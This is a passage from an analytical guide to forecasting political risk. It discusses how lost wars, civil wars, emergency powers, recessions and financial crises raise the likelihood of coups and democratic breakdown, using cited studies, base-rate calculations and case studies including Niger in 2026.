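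Regime type may also be a poor guide to which leaders get the blame. Croco and Weeks (2016) emphasise whether a leader was culpable, meaning responsible for taking the country into the war. People are more forgiving of a leader who inherited a war from an unconnected predecessor, even if he loses it. This would help explain why studies of regime type disagree, because a sample of defeated democrats may contain more inheritors than a sample of defeated dictators. The book's figures do not settle this, because they cover everyone who inherited a conflict and not just those who went on to lose it. Leaders who inherited a conflict were no safer from forcible removal than others, and about 1.6 times as likely to lose office by the rules.

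Other conditions made little difference to the multiplier for defeat. It was 16 whether the economy was growing or shrinking, so a recession does not seem to make a lost war more dangerous in relative terms. The multiplier was 14 in poor countries, 15 in middle-income ones and 38 in rich ones, but the interval for rich countries was wide enough to include the other two estimates.

### While the war lasts

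Leaders who started a conflict had less than a third of the usual hazard of forcible removal. In autocracies, the hazard was 0.15 times the usual level for leaders who started a conflict and 2.7 times for leaders whose country was the target. The lower hazard for leaders who start conflicts is surely due in part to choice, since leaders prefer to fight when and where they expect to do well. But insecure leaders are also more likely to start conflicts, which would raise the hazard in this group, so it is plausible that starting a conflict gives leaders some protection.

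Goemans suggests that a leader who picks the time and place of a war might forestall a coup by sending suspect officers and units to the front. Amin's invasion of Tanzania is an extreme case. When Tanzanian troops retook the border area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanian forces had been. The Tanzanian commanders concluded that these were mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and left to look like battle deaths. Goemans also lists Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 among the wars that leaders started to forestall a coup. Argentina's military president, Leopoldo Galtieri, fell within days of its surrender.

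*When War Helps Civil-Military Relations* (Piplani and Talmadge, 2016) found that long wars between states lower the risk of a coup. This is probably because officers at the front are busy and far from the capital, which makes a conspiracy hard to organise. They probably also have less reason to attempt a coup, since they share an enemy with the government and overthrowing it in the middle of a campaign could lose the war.

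A quiet army during a war is therefore weak evidence that a leader is safe, because the danger may come only after the outcome is clear. Averaging the risk over a four-year war that ends in defeat would hide a low risk for most of the war and a very high one at the end. Leaders know that defeat is dangerous, and this can affect how long they fight. Goemans argues that the rulers of Germany and Russia continued the First World War after they realised they were losing because they feared what would happen to them after a defeat. When a great power loses, its collapse can also endanger governments elsewhere that relied on it.

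### Coups during civil wars

The protection disappears in a civil war, when the army's enemy is inside the country. *Who Punishes the Leader?* (Sudduth 2021) reports a 2017 estimate by Curtis Bell and Sudduth that coup attempts are about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly one in four attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war.

These two numbers roughly agree. In Chiozza and Goemans's data, 1,448 of 10,959 leader-years, or 13%, fell during civil wars. If 13% of the years contain 24% of the coup attempts, the attempt rate is about 2.1 times as high in those years as in the others, compared with Bell and Sudduth's 1.8. The periods and samples differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that Bell and Sudduth's adjustments did not change the estimate much.

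A multiplier of 1.8 is small next to the one for a lost war, but it applies in every year of fighting, and civil wars can last decades. It should be applied to a peacetime rate, but Africa's rate of about 5% a year since 2020 includes countries at war. Assuming, for illustration, that a third of those country-years were at war, the peacetime rate would be 3.9% and the wartime rate 7.1%. Multiplying 5% by 1.82 would give a wartime rate of 9.1%, which is too high.

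A government fighting a rebellion needs a strong army to defeat the rebels, but a strong army is also better able to overthrow the government. Sudduth examines who in the state then tries to do so. She separates coalition insiders, who have a say in the regime's decisions, from coalition outsiders, who are typically junior and middle-ranking officers. Her central variable is again whether the leader is culpable, meaning that he was in power when the war began, or took over later but had political or family ties to those who were.

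One theory is that outsiders will act when a war goes badly under a culpable leader. They do the fighting, and each month under a poor commander-in-chief raises their chance of being killed. They may also want to end the war, which a culpable leader is reluctant to do because a compromise would mean admitting that he was wrong to fight. Insiders have less reason to act, because a successor from the ruling group inherits the blame and faces punishment himself if he loses.

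A leader who had no part in starting the war can negotiate more freely, but the negotiations create a different risk. Insiders, who are best placed to organise a coup, disagree over the terms and who will lose from them.

Sierra Leone had both kinds of coup in one war. The Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army, invaded in March 1991 and quickly took large parts of the east and south. President Joseph Momoh's soldiers lacked weapons, transport and proper pay. In April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers who had been at the front deposed Momoh. Strasser had not started the war, and senior members of his own junta, including the chief of defence staff, removed him in 1996.

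Sudduth tested the argument on wartime coup attempts between 1989 and 2015. Culpable leaders whose wars were going badly were more likely to face coups by outsiders, and leaders who were not culpable were more likely to face coups by insiders. She concludes that culpability affects who attempts a coup, but not how likely an attempt is. This contradicts the view that leaders who inherit a war are safe. When a new leader takes over a civil war, a forecaster should therefore not lower the estimate of overall coup risk, but should give more weight to a coup by insiders.

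### Niger in 2026

Niger's failed coup of 29 August 2026 shows a losing war turning soldiers against a junta. General Tchiani had justified his own 2023 coup partly by citing the elected government's failure to contain two jihadist groups, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin and the Islamic State's Sahel branch. According to an analysis by Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, published by allAfrica, violence increased after the takeover, and civilian and military casualties approached 2,000 in 2025. Attacks reached the capital, Niamey, including its airport, in January and June 2026. Meanwhile, Tchiani extended his rule until at least 2030, dissolved the political parties and promoted officers with personal ties to him.

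Warning signs had appeared in the lower ranks. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over living conditions and supply shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Later that year a junior officer publicly confronted General Moussa Salaou Barmou, a senior member of the junta, about the conduct of the war. The soldiers who fought in Niamey in August 2026 included men from the south-west, where the Islamic State branch has inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses.

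Ben Hammou describes this as a feedback loop. A junta takes power by promising security, concentrates authority and fails to provide that security. The junior officers who suffer the consequences come to see the junta as they saw the government it replaced. He sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso, where soldiers also seized power during insurgencies they have been unable to defeat.

Sudduth would expect plotters like these to move against a culpable leader, but it is not clear that Tchiani is one. The insurgency began before he took power, and he overthrew the president who was fighting it. This suggests that he is not culpable, in which case she would expect a coup from inside the junta. But he commanded that president's guard, so soldiers may see him as part of the old leadership. He may also have made himself responsible for the war by promising to win it, though Sudduth's definition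 of culpability does not cover that.

One failed coup is not enough evidence to choose between these readings or to estimate how much losing a civil war multiplies the risk of a coup. Bell and Sudduth's 82% compares civil war with peace and averages over winning and losing governments, so it probably understates the risk to a junta in Niger's position. The war is also not the only possible cause. The mutineers at Termit complained about food, equipment and neglect, and a poor government could fail its soldiers in those ways without an insurgency.

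## Estimating the risk when emergency powers are declared

Wars mainly endanger the people already in power, but they also give those people a reason to ask for extra powers, which an elected government can use to remove the limits on its own authority. The outcome to estimate is therefore democratic decline, not a coup. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) found that democracies are 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. That adds roughly one to two percentage points to the annual risk, though some of the increase probably reflects the kind of government that declares emergencies rather than the emergency itself.

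### What an emergency allows

Under a state of emergency, the law temporarily gives the executive powers it does not normally have. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that about 90% of constitutions provide for one. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Most constitutions with emergency provisions let the government restrict movement, ban demonstrations and strikes, and censor the press. Many also let the police search homes without a warrant, or let the head of state issue decrees. Armenia's 1995 constitution ruled out a vote of no confidence during an emergency.

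The legal grounds for declaring an emergency have widened. Between 1950 and 2017, the share of constitutions with emergency provisions that name war or aggression as a ground rose from 32% to 49%, and the share that name a disaster rose from 7% to 38%. The share that name internal security rose only from 32% to 39%, and only 8% name an economic emergency. These figures don't measure how often each kind of crisis leads to a declaration.

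A crisis strengthens the executive in ways beyond its formal powers. Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), in *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, a report for the Israel Democracy Institute, point out that a crisis dominates the news and parliament's agenda, so an abuse of power attracts less attention. The public may rally behind the government. Reliable information is also harder to get, so it is harder to judge whether a measure is necessary.

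### How temporary powers become lasting ones

Turkey followed the usual steps after its failed coup in 2016. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The purges reached the courts, leaving fewer independent judges to rule against the decrees. Meanwhile the government restricted political activity and pushed through a new constitutional system that moved power from parliament to the president. This let Erdoğan keep ruling by decree after the emergency ended in 2018.

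The steps can come in a different order. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the report, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary first rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions. From 2015 it kept the country under a succession of emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, sometimes several at once, and when one justification weakened, another was available.

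A leader can also get similar powers without declaring an emergency. In 2000 Venezuela's National Assembly passed a temporary law that let President Hugo Chávez legislate by decree, and he issued 49. In India, Narendra Modi's government has relied heavily on presidential orders for the same purpose. A study that counts only declared emergencies may put years like these in the comparison group, which would make emergencies look less dangerous than they are.

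### Where the 75% comes from

Lührmann and Rooney compared the risk of democratic decline with and without a declared state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, as described in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). V-Dem's expert ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Some were sudden, such as military coups, but in most an elected leader gradually expanded his power. Lührmann and Rooney combined these cases with two sources of data on declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

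The first edition of the study, Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%. Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the rise to 75% must come from changes in the coding or the model. In 2019 Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, a possible symptom of a sick democracy that might also speed up its decline. In 2020 they gave more weight to the idea that emergencies help leaders get around democratic processes. The larger estimate does not by itself support that idea, because emergencies could be just as strongly associated with democratic decline if they were only a symptom of it.

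The difference between 59% and 75% is also small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. If democracies spent a fifth of these years under an emergency, about 16 of the 54 declines would have happened during emergencies and 38 outside them. With so few cases, the true multiplier could be anywhere between about 1 and 3 because of chance alone.

### The absolute risk

If all 54 declines fell within the sample, they also give a rough baseline. The sample covers 60 countries over 43 years, or at most 2,580 country-years, so the rate of decline was at least 2.1% a year. Many of the 60 became democracies partway through the period. If the average country was a democracy for 30 of the 43 years, the rate was 3.0%.

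Both rates include the emergency years. Dividing either rate by 0.8 + 0.2 × *m* gives the rate without an emergency. Here *m* is the multiplier and 0.2 is the assumed share of years under an emergency.

| Overall rate of decline | Multiplier | Yearly risk without an emergency | Yearly risk under an emergency | Added risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 1.59 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 1.1 |
| 2.1% | 1.75 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
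| 3.0% | 1.59 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 1.6 |
| 3.0% | 1.75 | 2.6% | 4.6% | 2.0 |

Reading the 75% as an odds ratio would barely change these figures, but the length of the emergency matters much more. Using the figures in the bottom row, three years of emergency would raise the risk of a decline from 7.6% to 13.1%.

Most serious declines in democracy end in autocracy. Good Authority puts the share at 86% for declines that coincided with an emergency, and it seems to be about the same for declines in general. *Democracy in Trouble*, a study that pairs democracies that survived an executive's attacks with similar ones that did not, draws on a dataset in which 65 of 75 completed episodes of backsliding (87%) ended in breakdown. Declines therefore seem to be more common during emergencies, but no more likely to end in autocracy.

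### Whether the rules make a difference

Constitutions differ in how hard they make it to declare and prolong an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared 351 past and present constitutions and found that, over time, more have let the head of state declare an emergency, but more have also added checks.

| Rule | Share of emergency constitutions at the earlier date | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state can declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
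| Another body must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| The emergency has a time limit, and the legislature must approve an extension | just under 19% (1979) | 36% |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during the emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |

Some evidence suggests that these rules affect how governments behave. Dagan and Benvenisty cite a 2022 study in which Bjørnskov and Voigt found that making emergencies easy to declare and granting broad powers can lead to more rights abuses and more deaths. The increase in deaths is surprising because broad powers are usually defended as a way to save lives. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a study of consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, Peltz found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. The design of the emergency provisions also mattered.

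Countries with strict rules may also have stronger democracies, so these studies cannot attribute the whole difference to the rules. But leaders seldom write the rules they use. Almost all current emergency provisions date from the country's last new constitution, and only 17 countries have ever dropped theirs. This makes it less likely that today's would-be autocrats chose weak rules for themselves, although Orbán did. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) codes the formal rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012, so researchers can compare countries long before the current wave of democratic decline.

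### Germany, El Salvador and South Korea

In Germany in 1930, El Salvador in 2022 and South Korea in 2024, the law gave the legislature control over emergency powers, but only South Korea's legislature stopped the executive.

Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures and suspend basic rights, but the parliament, the Reichstag, could require him to withdraw the measures. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than a hundred times, and the republic survived. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plans. President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them by decree, and the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree before the next one could meet.

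The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed. Fearing another election, the Social Democrats let Brüning's later decrees stand, so the Reichstag stopped using its right to revoke them. By 1932 the president was issuing far more decrees than the Reichstag was passing laws. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The next month, the day after a fire at the Reichstag, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police used it to arrest Communist deputies. In March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. *When Democracy Breaks* lists Germany among the countries where democracy returned only after an outside power had defeated them in war. India, by contrast, recovered from its 1970s emergency by itself.

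El Salvador's legislature supported the emergency declared in March 2022. President Nayib Bukele's party had won control of the Legislative Assembly in 2021, and the Assembly had immediately dismissed the constitutional judges and the attorney general. The replacement judges then ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term. The emergency began almost a year after the dismissals, when gangs killed dozens of people in one weekend. The Assembly suspended several rights of people under arrest, including prompt access to a lawyer, for 30 days, then renewed the emergency every month for more than three years. During that time the police arrested more than 80,000 people. Killings fell steeply, and Bukele easily won re-election in 2024. In 2025 the Assembly abolished the limit on presidential terms.

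El Salvador had two of the checks in the table, a short time limit and a requirement that the legislature approve each extension. They did little because Bukele's party controlled the legislature. The attack on the courts had already begun before the emergency. The emergency probably helped Bukele more by making him popular enough to change the constitution with little resistance.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-Yeol, declared martial law. An order banned political activity, and the army was ordered to seize the National Assembly and the election commission. The constitution required Yoon to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members asked him to, and opposition parties held a majority. Parliamentary staff and a large crowd got in the soldiers' way, and some of the security forces hesitated. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 members had reached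 the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Unlike Hindenburg, Yoon could not dissolve the legislature, and unlike Bukele, he faced one that his opponents controlled. But the soldiers could have kept the members out if they had followed their orders more quickly, and the constitution might then have made no difference.

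### Do emergencies cause the decline?

Governments that are already weakening democracy may be the most likely to declare emergencies. In most of these cases, the weakening began before the emergency. Bukele's party removed the judges before the emergency in El Salvador. In the Israel Democracy Institute's account, South Korea's decline began in 2013, eleven years before martial law, and India's began in 2014, several years before the government used emergency measures to help end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Erdoğan's government had tightened its control of the courts and the media before the 2016 emergency. Venezuela is less clear, because Chávez began using emergency-like powers almost as soon as he took office.

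The Institute concludes that emergencies speed up a decline that has already begun. Turkey is good evidence for this, because a government without emergency powers would have struggled to dismiss so many people so quickly. But Dagan and Benvenisty chose five countries that had all declined substantially, so their comparison cannot show how often an emergency does no lasting harm. They acknowledge that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

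Selection alone could also explain a multiplier this small. Suppose that one democracy in ten has a leader who wants to weaken it and a 15% yearly risk of serious decline, while the others have a 2% risk. If such leaders spend half their years under an emergency and other governments a fifth, the risk is 4.8% in emergency years and 2.8% in other years. That is a multiplier of 1.7, even though emergencies in this example have no effect on the risk. The controls for development and inequality would not remove this bias, because they do not measure leaders' intentions.

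Peltz's work is the most useful test of this objection. He found that emergencies declared over domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. A leader can provoke or exaggerate unrest, but cannot decide when an earthquake strikes. If the powers alone did the damage, emergencies after disasters should be harmful too. However, these may be shorter and cover a smaller area, so their effect could be too small for a study to detect. The result suggests that emergency powers are dangerous mainly when a leader wants to use them against opponents or when the crisis itself divides the country.

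The 75% figure is therefore most useful to a forecaster who knows only that a democracy has declared an emergency. If the government has already purged the courts, the forecast should start from a higher baseline and use a smaller multiplier, because the 75% already includes some of the risk associated with such purges. If a country with independent courts and an active opposition declares an emergency after a natural disaster, the multiplier is probably close to one.

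## Recessions, national income and democratic breakdown

Falling incomes roughly double a democracy's risk of breaking down in the following year. That adds many percentage points to the risk in a very poor country and few, if any, in a rich one. The standard figures come from *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997), which studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and left out six that depended on oil. Democracies broke down 5.2% of the time in the year after income per head fell or stood still, and 1.6% of the time in the year after it rose. Przeworski and Limongi continued this work with Michael Alvarez and José Antonio Cheibub in the book *Democracy and Development* (2000).

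### How the risk varies with income

Poverty explains part of the raw multiplier of 3.3, because poor democracies break down more often and also have more years without income growth. Income failed to grow in a third of the years when democracies had incomes below $2,000 a head and in a sixth of the years when they had incomes above $7,000. The table groups Przeworski and Limongi's counts by income, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The same incomes in 2005 dollars are about a third higher.

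| Income per head | Breakdowns after a year without growth | Breakdowns after a year of growth | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 5 of 23 (21.7%) | 4 of 49 (8.2%) | 2.7 |
| $1,001–2,000 | 7 of 84 (8.3%) | 7 of 161 (4.3%) | 1.9 |
| $2,001–4,000 | 5 of 82 (6.1%) | 7 of 252 (2.8%) | 2.2 |
| $4,001–7,000 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 2 of 274 (0.7%) | 4.1 |
| Over $7,000 | 0 of 107 (0%) | 0 of 512 (0%) | – |
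| All democracies | 19 of 363 (5.2%) | 20 of 1,248 (1.6%) | 3.3 |

Among democracies with similar incomes, the risk of breakdown was about 2.3 times as high in years without growth as in years with growth (95% interval 1.3 to 4.3). This ratio shows no clear trend with income, but the baseline risk falls steeply as income rises. A year without growth therefore added nearly 14 percentage points to the risk in the poorest democracies and about 3 points in those with incomes between $2,001 and $4,000.

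Newer data suggest a similar or slightly smaller effect. Treisman used several democracy ratings, with data up to about 2020, and found that on most of them each extra percentage point of growth was associated with a 6% to 8% lower hazard of breakdown. A swing from 3% growth to a 3% contraction would multiply the hazard by about 1.4 to 1.7. The baseline risk has also fallen since 1990 because coups are rarer. Using the older multiplier of about 2.3, a democracy with a 1% yearly risk in normal times would have a risk of about 2.3% after a recession.

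Researchers disagree about how long a slump has to last to raise the risk of democratic breakdown. Przeworski and Limongi found that the political effect came one year later and that growth in earlier years made no difference. Krishnarajan's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, cites two later studies in which only recessions of three or five years mattered, and a third in which the link disappeared without a few influential cases. The original data include only 19 breakdowns after bad years, so a few cases could easily have this much influence.

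### The income threshold

No democracy in Przeworski and Limongi's data fell at a per capita income above $6,055, the level in Argentina in 1975, the year before a junta overthrew President Isabel Perón. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that income. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell.

The income threshold of about $6,000, above which no democracy in the data broke down, depends heavily on Argentina. In every other country where democracy fell, income was below about $4,000, except in Uruguay in 1973, where it was just over. The evidence about recessions in rich democracies is also thinner than it first appears. Przeworski and Limongi write that rich democracies went through 252 years of crisis without a breakdown, but their table has only 136 years without growth in democracies with incomes above $6,000. That many years without a breakdown would not be surprising even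 if the true risk were 2% a year.

The threshold held for about 25 years after the data end. Jason Brownlee's *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (Good Authority, 2016) put it at $8,043 in 2005 dollars and identified Turkey as the first likely exception. Turkey's income in 2010 was more than a quarter above Argentina's in 1975. Its three earlier military interventions, in 1960, 1971 and 1980, all happened when its income was well below the threshold. Brownlee thought in March 2016 that Turkey might still remain a democracy, but the emergency rule and new constitution that followed make that hard to defend. V-Dem's researchers later classed Hungary, a richer country, as an electoral autocracy too.

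In both countries an elected leader damaged democracy, and Turkey's economy had been growing quickly. High income may protect democracies better against coups than against their own governments, but the evidence is mixed. In Treisman's models, higher income was associated with a lower risk of both kinds of breakdown. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, reports more than 100 statistical models of democratic erosion in the twenty-first century. Inequality consistently predicted erosion, and national income was a weaker and less consistent predictor. Treisman, by contrast, found no link between inequality and breakdown.

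These results may be compatible, since a democracy can erode without becoming an autocracy. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that economic development still sustains multiparty politics, and that democracies have usually survived backsliding. On that view, a rich democracy can erode somewhat and still be unlikely to break down, though Turkey and Hungary show that breakdown is possible.

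### Why poverty and recession might matter separately

Przeworski and Limongi explain the effect of income as a choice between sharing national income and fighting for all of it. In a democracy, each political side can expect some share. A side that fights for dictatorship suffers losses in the fight but takes everything if it wins. They argue that taking everything is worth less in a rich country, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, and that a poor country recovers faster from the destruction.

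Przeworski and Limongi's argument that wealth protects democracy works only if doubling one's income is worth less to the rich than to the poor, which is a stronger assumption than they state. If doubling is worth the same to both, taking everything instead of half is equally tempting in rich and poor countries. *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003) raises a different objection. Its formal model of the argument also implies that dictators in richer countries should be more willing to hold elections, which Przeworski and Limongi deny.

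A recession barely changes a country's level of income, so it must affect the risk of democratic breakdown in some other way. Treisman's main model implies that a 5% fall in income would raise the hazard of breakdown by only about 3% if income level were all that mattered, but that growth of −5% instead of 3% nearly doubles it. The likelier channels are anger at the government, cuts to military pay or budgets, and crowds that make it easier for plotters to claim public support.

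John Londregan and Keith Poole (1990) studied poverty and coups in 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. According to Przeworski and Limongi, Londregan and Poole found coups 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the richest, and less likely when the economy was growing. They used the term "coup trap" to describe how poverty makes a coup more likely and one coup makes the next more likely. If coups also slow growth, as research on their economic costs suggests, they help keep a country poor.

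The results of Gassebner and colleagues leave open the possibility that the coup trap partly reflects lasting weaknesses that cause repeated coups in some countries, rather than an effect of earlier coups. The finding on growth is also less secure than the one on poverty, since Krishnarajan lists Londregan and Poole among the studies that found no significant effect of economic crisis.

### Does higher income protect democracy?

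Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argue in *Income and Democracy* that each country's history shaped both its economy and its politics, which may explain why rich countries are stable democracies. When they added country fixed effects, the link between income and democracy disappeared. In related work, the link between income and transitions to and from democracy also disappeared.

If this result is right, making a poor democracy richer would not in itself make it less likely to break down, though income would still help forecast breakdown. The result also concerns the level of income, so it provides little evidence about recessions, which can raise the risk even in a country where long-run income has no effect on politics.

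Boix and Stokes wrote before this challenge, in reply to Przeworski and Limongi, but their evidence is relevant to it. Of the 20 countries that entered the post-1950 data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were already democracies. If growth before 1950 had helped to make them democratic, a study that starts in 1950 would treat the result as a fixed feature of each country, so Boix and Stokes went back to 1850. They estimate that before 1925 the yearly chance that a non-democracy would become democratic rose from under 5% at an income of $1,000 to more than 20% at $3,500. After 1945 the effect was much smaller.

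Their models do not give each country its own baseline, so they cannot rule out the older historical causes that Acemoglu and colleagues propose. They also found that income protected existing democracies much less before the Second World War than after it. Boix's later article, *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, argues that development encourages and stabilises democracy, but that the strength of the effect depends on conditions.

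In another reply, *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015), Treisman found that higher income leads to more democratic government mainly over 10 to 20 years, and usually after a dictator has left office. Yearly comparisons can miss such a slow effect. But the finding concerns how dictatorships end, so it is not evidence that income prevents democracies from breaking down.

Poor democracies may be fragile largely because their states are weak. In Treisman's later models, income no longer had a significant effect on breakdown once he added measures of inequality, oil income and the state's administrative capacity. But capacity and income are so closely correlated (0.86) that it is hard to separate their effects, and the extra variables cut the main sample from 3,656 country-years to 2,089.

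### Consolidated democracies

Some democracies seem to come through recessions with little danger of a coup. The political scientist Milan Svolik calls a democracy consolidated when its risk of returning to dictatorship has fallen by a large and lasting amount. Nobody can observe consolidation directly, so he infers it from how long democracies survive. In a 2008 study, he modelled democracies as a mixture of two groups, one at risk and one effectively safe, and estimated which characteristics make a democracy likely to belong to each.

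A democracy's survival is evidence that its risk of breakdown is low. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new democracies have a 5% yearly risk of breakdown and the other half have none. After 20 years, only 36% of the vulnerable half will have survived, so they will make up about a quarter of the remaining democracies. The average risk will have fallen from 2.5% to 1.3% a year, although no individual democracy has become safer. If a recession doubles the risk in the vulnerable group, it adds 2.5 percentage points to the average risk of new democracies but only 1.3 points to the average risk of 20-year-old ones.

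According to Treisman, Svolik's 2015 study found that a democracy's odds of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years. Svolik also found that democracies consolidated against coups but not against takeovers by elected leaders, and that recessions raised the risk of a coup only in democracies that had not yet consolidated.

A forecaster should therefore apply a recession multiplier for coups mainly to young democracies. The estimated coup risk for an old democracy with no recent coups probably needs little adjustment. But an analyst can never be certain that a democracy is consolidated, because the evidence is its survival so far. A democracy's age also offers little protection against an elected leader who wants to stay in power.

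### When economic crises topple regimes

Krishnarajan found that the many statistical studies of economic crisis and political instability are split almost evenly on whether crises have an effect. He argues that they disagree because a crisis topples a regime only if several steps follow one another. People must first become unhappy with the economy, then blame the regime rather than foreigners or bankers. Protesters, rebels or officers must then challenge the regime, and it must be too weak to resist. An average over all crises combines cases in which every step happens with many in which the sequence stops early.

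Krishnarajan thinks most researchers measure economic crises badly because they use growth in a single year. If an economy shrinks by 10%, then 8%, then 6%, its growth rate is improving while its people are getting poorer. A 4% growth rate can mean a boom or the first year of recovery from a deep slump, when unemployment is still high. He compared different measures and found that long slumps and high inflation were more destabilising than sudden shocks, yearly fluctuations, and debt, currency and banking crises.

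His other tests look at conditions that make a regime more or less vulnerable:

- In Western Europe since 1976, a national election during an economic crisis lastingly increased dissatisfaction with the regime itself, as well as with politicians.
- Across the world since 1945, competitive elections during crises raised the risk of a coup attempt. In democracies they increased mass protest, and in autocracies they increased repression.
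- Among democracies since 1903, a well-run bureaucracy made breakdown during a crisis less likely, probably because it could relieve more of the hardship.
- Among autocracies since 1875, income from natural resources made leaders less likely to lose office by force during a crisis.

Resource income helps an autocrat because it keeps coming in when the rest of the economy shrinks, pays for repression and makes it easier to borrow abroad. The ruling families of Kuwait and Oman survived long recessions. Ferdinand Marcos, who had no such income in the Philippines, fell in 1986 after three years of crisis turned business owners and the poor against him. But Hastings Banda survived two recessions in Malawi without oil wealth, so resources are only one source of protection.

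These studies are better designed than most earlier work. Krishnarajan compares each country only with itself, controls for worldwide shocks and trends, and uses the state of the world economy as an instrument for crises at home. The instrument is open to doubt because a world slump can also cut foreign aid or bring down a friendly government next door, and either could weaken a regime without a recession at home. His test for autocracies also counts forced removals of leaders, some of which, like the assassination of South Korea's President Park Chung-hee in 1979, left the regime in place.

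If Krishnarajan is right, the average multiplier of 2.3 fits few countries. For example, if half of all democracies had enough protection to keep their multiplier at one, the other half would need a multiplier of 3.6 to produce that average, assuming equal baseline risks. A forecaster who knows that a country has a weak bureaucracy, high inflation and an upcoming election should therefore use a multiplier above 2.3.

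### The interwar democracies

The Great Depression hit most of the world's democracies within a few years, which makes it useful for comparing those that broke down with those that survived. Boix and Stokes count 28 democracies in 1924 and fewer than half as many by the Second World War. The Depression cannot explain all of these losses, because democracy had already ended in Italy, Poland and Lithuania by 1926, after the inflation and turmoil that followed the First World War. Treisman also lists seven European democracies destroyed by invasion between 1938 and 1940, including Czechoslovakia, France and Norway.

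Krishnarajan lists 17 democracies that survived the interwar crises, including Britain, the United States, Sweden, Czechoslovakia and Costa Rica. The list also includes Finland, which Przeworski and Limongi count as a democracy that fell in 1930. Germany's democracy fell in 1933 and Austria's in 1934. The size of the slump cannot explain why some democracies fell and others survived, because the American depression was about as deep as the German one.

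Income does not neatly separate the democracies that broke down from those that survived. Przeworski and Limongi guess that income per head was about $1,470 in Germany in 1933 and $1,830 in Austria in 1934. Both were far below the later threshold, but so were many of the survivors. Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Norway had not reached $5,000 even by 1950. This fits Boix and Stokes's finding that income protected democracies less before 1945.

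Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke (2013) compared votes for far-right parties opposed to the political system across interwar elections. These parties did better where the economy had shrunk, and total growth over several years mattered more than growth at the time of the vote. The effect was strongest in countries with a short history of democracy, an existing extremist party and an electoral system that let small parties into parliament, and where governments let the depression drag on.

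Germany met all of these conditions. Its democracy dated from 1919, the Nazis already had seats before the slump, and its banks failed in 1931 while the government was still cutting spending. Britain and the United States had much older democracies and voting systems that kept small parties out. But Czechoslovakia, Finland and Ireland were all new states, and by Krishnarajan's count their democracies survived. A short democratic history therefore raises the risk of breakdown but does not make it certain. Extremist parties' gains at the polls are also only one step towards breakdown. The Nazis had no majority when President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor.

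The study contradicts Przeworski and Limongi's claim that only the last year's growth matters, but the two measure different outcomes. It may take several bad years to build an extremist party but only one to set off a coup. An estimate of the risk from a long slump should allow for both the cumulative and the single-year effects.

Germany also shows how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of reference class. Treisman's model put its risk in 1932 at under 2.6%. In Przeworski and Limongi's postwar data, democracies at Germany's income broke down in 8.3% of cases after a year without growth, which would imply a cumulative risk of about 23% over three such years in a row. These higher estimates come from a cruder method and a later period in which coups were common, but they use the two facts about Germany that a contemporary could most easily have known, its income and its lack of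 growth.

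## Debt defaults, currency crashes, hyperinflation and banking crises

Financial crises shorten leaders' time in office but rarely end regimes. In the six months after a currency crash, the leader of a developing country is about 1.6 times as likely as usual to lose office, and most who do seem to leave through an election or resignation. Banking crises push voters towards far-right parties for about five years. The risk of a coup probably rises most when the government can no longer pay its soldiers, or when officers side with protesters against it.

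### How often leaders fall

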